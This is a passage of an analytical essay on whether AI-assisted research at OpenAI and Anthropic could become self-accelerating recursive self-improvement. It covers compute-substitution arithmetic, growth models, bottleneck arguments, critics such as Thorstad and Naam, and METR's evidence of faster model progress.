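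These three percentages are enough to work out roughly how much of the compute was involved. Let *A* be the Astra-class allocation before the restriction and *B* the allocation to all other models. The increase in *B* was 85% of the decrease in *A*, so

0.172*B* = 0.85 × 0.592*A*

which gives *B* ≈ 2.9*A*. Astra-class models therefore had about a quarter of the compute in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed. A week later they had about a tenth, but the total had fallen by only about 2%.

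People clearly controlled which model ran on the chips. But they did not slow the research as a whole by anywhere near 59%, because researchers found other uses for the chips. OpenAI expects this to happen whenever it introduces new controls, since compute is valuable and flexible. The substitution may still have held back some of OpenAI's work, because an experiment on an older model can't always replace one on Astra. Still, restricting a single model will probably slow AI research much less than it reduces the use of that model.

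The delay to Astra was also short. OpenAI released the model in early September, about four weeks after restricting it. That may have been all the time it needed to make Astra safe enough, but competition gives every AI company a reason to keep its pauses short, even when it could stop for longer. Axios reported that in February Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training powerful models if their abilities outgrew its control over them.

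OpenAI said in September that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full recursive self-improvement (RSI). It added that rapid RSI isn't necessarily something it should pursue, and that the decision should depend on whether people can keep control and on informed democratic choices. Anthropic takes a similar position. In December, Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that, given how uncertain alignment is, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

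Both companies therefore treat full RSI as something that hasn't happened yet, but they don't think it is remote. Pachocki wrote that, based on OpenAI's internal results, he strongly expects the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, with the systems of the next few years increasingly driving their own development. He thinks the hard part will be getting there "in a way that keeps people a part of the continued improvement ...".

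## Whether AI-assisted research speeds itself up

If agents double the speed of OpenAI's research, the next model takes half as long to make. Research could then stay at that speed for years. In an intelligence explosion, each better model would also speed up work on the next one, so the pace would keep rising. The two cases would be hard to tell apart for the first year or so.

### The limit set by unautomated work

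Suppose AI makes a share *p* of research time *s* times faster and doesn't affect the rest. A project that used to take a month now takes 1 − *p* months for the unaffected part and *p*/*s* months for the other part. Research as a whole becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. If agents do half of the work ten times faster, the gain is 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Even infinitely fast agents couldn't raise it above 2, because the other half would take as long as before.

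Increasing the share of the work that agents can do helps much more. If they did 90% of it ten times faster, research would go 5.3 times faster, and the limit would be 10. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) presents an economic model that separates these two kinds of progress. In it, better technology gets more research out of the same compute and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Each time that share halves, the limit doubles. Research could therefore keep accelerating despite a limit of 2 today, as long as each new AI model takes over more of the work.

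### A simple growth model

The speed-up formula ignores the fact that research gets harder as the easy ideas run out. Economists often describe this with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, measured by how much work it gets out of a given amount of compute, and let *R* be research effort. The growth rate of *A* is

(1/*A*) d*A*/d*t* = *c* *R*^*λ* *A*^(−*β*)

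where *c* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is below 1 when researchers duplicate one another's work, and a larger *β* means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. With *λ* = 0.6, doubling the research effort makes *A* grow about 1.5 times as fast. With *β* = 0.4, each doubling of *A* cuts its growth rate by about a quarter if effort stays the same.

If a fixed number of people do the research, progress therefore slows down. Tom Davidson and colleagues ask what happens once AI can do research as well as people. In their approach, set out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the amount of AI labour is the quality of the software, *A*, multiplied by the compute it runs on, *K*. If compute is fixed, *R* rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*), so growth accelerates only when *λ* exceeds *β*.

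But researchers also need compute for their experiments, however clever they are. If thinking has a weight of *α* in research and experiments have the remaining 1 − *α*, then

*R* = (*AK*)^*α* *K*^(1−*α*) = *A*^*α* *K*

The growth rate is now proportional to *K*^*λ* *A*^(*αλ* − *β*), so without more compute, growth accelerates only when *αλ* exceeds *β*. With *α* = 0.5 and the same illustrative values as before, *αλ* is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which is less than the *β* of 0.4. Growth therefore doesn't accelerate without more compute, even though *λ* still exceeds *β*.

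| With compute fixed | Research needs only AI labour | Research also needs experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of *A* is proportional to | *A*^0.2 | *A*^(−0.1) |
| Each doubling of *A* takes | 13% less time than the last | 7% more time than the last |
| After ten doublings, the next one takes | a quarter as long as the first | twice as long as the first |

In the first case, if the first doubling took a year, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. In the second, progress would continue but keep slowing.

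More compute can make up for ideas getting harder to find. In the second case, *K* has to grow by only about 12% for each doubling of *A* to keep progress at a constant rate. The world's supply of AI computing power has been more than doubling every year, so progress could accelerate for some years. But it would slow again if people stopped buying chips.

In the gradual reading of Altman's claim, coding agents help to improve the software and also bring in revenue, which pays for the chips that the research needs. If better software brought in enough money to raise compute by more than 12% for each doubling of *A*, the combined loop would accelerate even though the software loop couldn't do so by itself. That acceleration would also depend on how quickly people can build chip factories and power stations.

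These equations assume that improvements feed back immediately. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can't become infinite at a finite date unless the time each round of improvement takes shrinks towards zero. A new frontier model needs a training run, so in practice that time has a minimum. Progress could still be faster than exponential if each generation brought a larger improvement than the last. That would be like the true double exponential that Altman's argument in *The Merge* needed.

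### Can cleverer research replace compute?

The weight *α* may change as AI labour becomes abundant. If thinking and experiments are good substitutes, a company with many AI researchers and few chips can plan its experiments better and run fewer of them, and *α* rises towards 1. If they are strong complements, extra ideas can't be tested until chips are free, and *α* falls towards 0.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, was the first attempt to measure how well labour can substitute for compute in frontier AI research. Its two models gave opposite results. In the baseline model, compute and labour were strong substitutes, so compute wouldn't necessarily hold back an intelligence explosion. The second model allowed for the growing compute needs of frontier experiments, and its elasticity of substitution was about zero, meaning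 that ten times as many researchers would achieve almost nothing extra without more chips. Whitfill and Wu had limited data, particularly on research compute and wages.

The second answer probably describes frontier research better, at least for ideas that researchers can't test on a small model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that new algorithms have made pretraining 2.5 times as efficient each year at frontier scale, but only 1.5 times at small scale. This suggests that some of the most valuable ideas help only in large training runs. An AI company that found such ideas could still need to buy chips for years before benefiting from them.

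Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute, *T*, multiplied by the smaller of *T* and *A*, the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms alone can then never raise capability above *T*². But they note that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If it stopped growing, researchers might look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, though nobody knows how many of those exist.

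Adding more agents creates a separate problem, which *λ* represents. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay for the newsletter Interconnects, argues that models will become central to AI development, but that adding agents and compute also increases repetition and waste. It predicts that progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight. Phil Trammell's July report for Epoch AI, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), argues that limits on working in parallel could delay a singularity even after AI has automated research. Agents can test many separate ideas at once, but when an idea depends on the result of an earlier experiment, they have to wait for that experiment to finish.

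An AI company could help settle this by randomly giving its teams different amounts of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues admit that this would be expensive, and suggest a survey as a cheaper alternative. The company could ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either one alone would add little but doubling both would add a lot, the two are complements.

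### How strong is the loop?

Cunningham and colleagues wrote the most detailed attempt to estimate whether the loop can sustain itself. They multiply three quantities, and progress accelerates without more outside resources only if the product exceeds 1:

- **The return to research.** This is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, and it corresponds to *λ*/*β* in the growth model. They estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of 1.
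- **The effect of efficiency on capability.** They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Raising the score by one point takes about 15% more efficient software.
- **The effect of capability on research.** This is how much research effort rises when the models gain one ECI point. It is the least certain of the three.

A return of 1 means that a 15% improvement in efficiency takes about 15% more research effort. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if each additional ECI point raises research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

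The actual gain seems to have been smaller. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Even if that is right, a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9% per point, compounded.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In May, METR (2026) raised similar doubts about a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report, citing the sample size, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys. If the true gain was twofold, each point corresponded to about 4%.

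But the 15% threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates of how fast software efficiency grows, and the choice changes the answer. If research effort triples each year in every case, the thresholds are:

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed for each ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold, their choice | 1 | 15% |
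| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The tenfold estimate comes from Anson Ho of Epoch AI, and it would put the 9% figure above the threshold. The loop would then already be strong enough to accelerate without more compute. But this result requires both the highest estimate of software progress and a productivity figure that is probably exaggerated. With a twofold gain in productivity, the loop stays below the threshold in every row.

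The 9% is also an average over more than a year, during which coding agents improved enormously. If productivity had doubled over just the last five points, each point would have raised it by 15%. Cunningham and colleagues accept that the effect is probably growing, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

They also suggest estimating the effect of capability from what companies spend. If a company divides its research budget efficiently, the share it spends on running agents indicates how much the agents contribute. Under their estimates of the value of smarter models relative to more copies of the same model, agents would have to take up at least half of the research budget to meet the 15% threshold. At the low end of those estimates, even the whole budget wouldn't be enough. No AI company has published this share. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in coding inference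 shows that the share was rising fast in the first half of 2026, but not how high it was.

In a note for METR (2026) dated 22 July, three days before the podcast, two of the paper's authors wrote that bottlenecks might make an acceleration fizzle out. They did not think the evidence for any of the bottlenecks was overwhelming, and said they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

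### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks such uncertainty should count against the singularity hypothesis. In the version he criticises, machines become many times more intelligent than any human within months or years. He argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (summarised by Riley Harris) that this claim is extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence.

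His first reason for doubt is that ideas get harder to find. Chip makers roughly doubled the density of transistors every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by one estimate research productivity fell 18-fold over that period. His other reasons are that one slow component can hold up the whole process, that money and physics impose limits, and that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold in 50 years without a matching rise in computers' intelligence. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance.

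The history of chips is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than it looks. An 18-fold fall in productivity means the industry needed 18 times the research effort to keep up the same growth rate. Effort therefore doubled a little over four times, while chip density doubled more than 21 times, so *λ*/*β* in the growth model was about 5. If research effort had risen in proportion to the quality of the chips, progress would have accelerated dramatically. That didn't happen, because better chips don't do chip research by themselves. Runaway growth is possible even with strongly diminishing returns, so it matters more how much of the research better AI can do.

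Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer. One reader replied to Harris that intelligent systems find ways around bottlenecks, and that bottlenecks didn't stop programs from playing chess and Go better than any human. But a program can play millions of practice games, each using very little computing power, while a single experiment at the frontier of AI may take thousands of chips. The reply works for research that agents can do with small experiments, but much less well for research that needs large ones.

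Thorstad also criticises the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers compared Alan Turing, who designed the computer, with an average person, who would have designed almost nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that the comparison shows at most that the claim holds at some level of intelligence, while a singularity requires it to keep holding as intelligence rises. He is right, and an estimate of the loop's strength in 2026 likewise doesn't show that the loop will stay that strong. Even if an ECI point were worth 15% more research effort today, it might be worth only 5% once agents had found the easy improvements.

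Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration that ends this way a "growth spurt". Even a loop that stopped after two years might produce models far better than anyone had planned for, though it would not produce the godlike machines Thorstad doubts.

### Naam's case against an imminent explosion

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published on 27 September, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself and expects very rapid progress. But he estimates that this feedback loop would need to be roughly 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away.

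His chart of the loop's strength links to Cunningham and colleagues' model. If he used their 15% threshold, his estimate means that each ECI point is equivalent to only 1.5–3% more research effort, or a total gain of 1.3 to 1.6 times over the 16 points. That is plausible, since OpenAI's November survey implied that agents made researchers about 1.7 times as productive. If that gain came over the same 16 points, the loop would have to be nearly five times stronger to reach the threshold. The shortfall would be larger if some of the researchers' extra productivity was wasted for lack of chips.

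According to Smith's summary, Naam also argued that OpenAI's data showed AI could automate only short pieces of research, that each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the last, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and compute. Naam saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating. He wrote a second article arguing that large groups of agents are less effective than many people believe.

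The argument from short tasks is the most vulnerable, because agents have been completing longer tasks each year. The argument from rising costs is stronger. In November the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of it cost more than the last. This is what we would expect if the gradual reading is right, because progress can speed up while each step costs more, as long as spending grows faster than the cost per step.

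The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees with Naam and expects superintelligence by 2030, as he explained in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). In an earlier essay, which Smith quotes, Patel argued that AI research is surprisingly similar to mathematics, because both reward persistence and the ability to connect distant ideas, and both produce results that people can check. Where AI has had thousands of rounds of practice on checkable problems, it has gone from worse than most humans to better than the best within a few years. Patel adds that today's AIs already work at about ten times human speed.

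His comparison is persuasive for kernels, debugging and small training experiments. It is weaker for the most expensive research, because a computer can check a proof with little computing power, while testing a new way to train a frontier model may take a large training run. An agent that thinks ten times as fast still has to wait for the run to finish. Patel's argument therefore depends on how much agents can learn from small experiments, a question Whitfill and Wu couldn't settle.

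The day after Naam's article, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*). They urged governments to act. Someone could accept Naam's estimate and still agree with them, because he admits that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

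### What would show acceleration

A single rise in the speed of progress doesn't show that research is speeding itself up. In a comment under Harris's summary, a defender of Thorstad's paper distinguished *accelerated* growth, which has jumped to a higher rate, from *accelerating* growth, whose rate keeps rising. For example, if AI capabilities improved by 7 points one year and 14 points in each of the next three, AI could have doubled the speed of research once. Yearly gains of 7, 14, 28 and 56 points would mean that something had to keep speeding up the research.

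Increased spending might explain an acceleration in AI research. To show that the acceleration sustains itself, an AI company would have to separate the effect of better AI from the effect of more chips and staff. The most useful measurement would be how fast software efficiency grows, calculated from the compute each new model needs to match an older one. The company would also need to publish how much it spends on researchers, experiments and agents, so that outsiders could tell whether efficiency was growing faster than spending.

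*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a more direct test. It uses the term "recursive gain" for cases where a system helps build a new one that is better at making improvements, because the new system needs less work for a similar step or gets further on the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires this to continue across a whole sequence of systems. A company could test for it by giving several generations of models the same research problem and the same amount of compute, then comparing how much each improved on the starting point. The result would not depend on how many chips the company had bought in the meantime.

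Some published measures of AI growth are accelerating for reasons that have little to do with research. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Combined revenue would therefore have grown faster as Anthropic's share of it rose, even if neither company's growth had sped up.

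The best evidence of acceleration comes from METR's study of Anthropic, published in November. METR used Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which also covers unreleased models. It estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

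This answers Naam's point that there was no sign of acceleration, at least for one company. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In August 2025, before most of this happened, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute (which combines hardware and better algorithms) would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 8%. Anthropic seems to have achieved a good part of that speedup in a year.

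However, the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the data, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change. METR also thought factors other than AI had influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Most of the tasks have clear answers, and agents may be getting better at such tasks much faster than at choosing what to research.

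Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, emphasises that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, goes further and writes that a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away. But METR compared only two periods, so its data fit a single jump to a higher speed about as well as the start of a runaway acceleration, which is a much bigger claim. METR also ruled out only faster growth in training compute, while the self-sustaining condition requires progress to accelerate without growth in any outside resource, including chips for experiments.

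In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July, ten days before the podcast, had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Altman may therefore have been describing a change that had begun at more than one company. But METR reached this view in November, and it doesn't show how fast OpenAI was progressing.

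OpenAI has published figures on agent use, task completion and test scores, but no comparable series for the pace of its own progress. Better tests may not be enough to measure that pace. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. The most informative result would be a second increase in how fast Anthropic's scores grow. If that rate about doubled again over the next year, while the company's staff and its compute for training and experiments grew no faster than before, a one-time speed-up would no longer be a good explanation.
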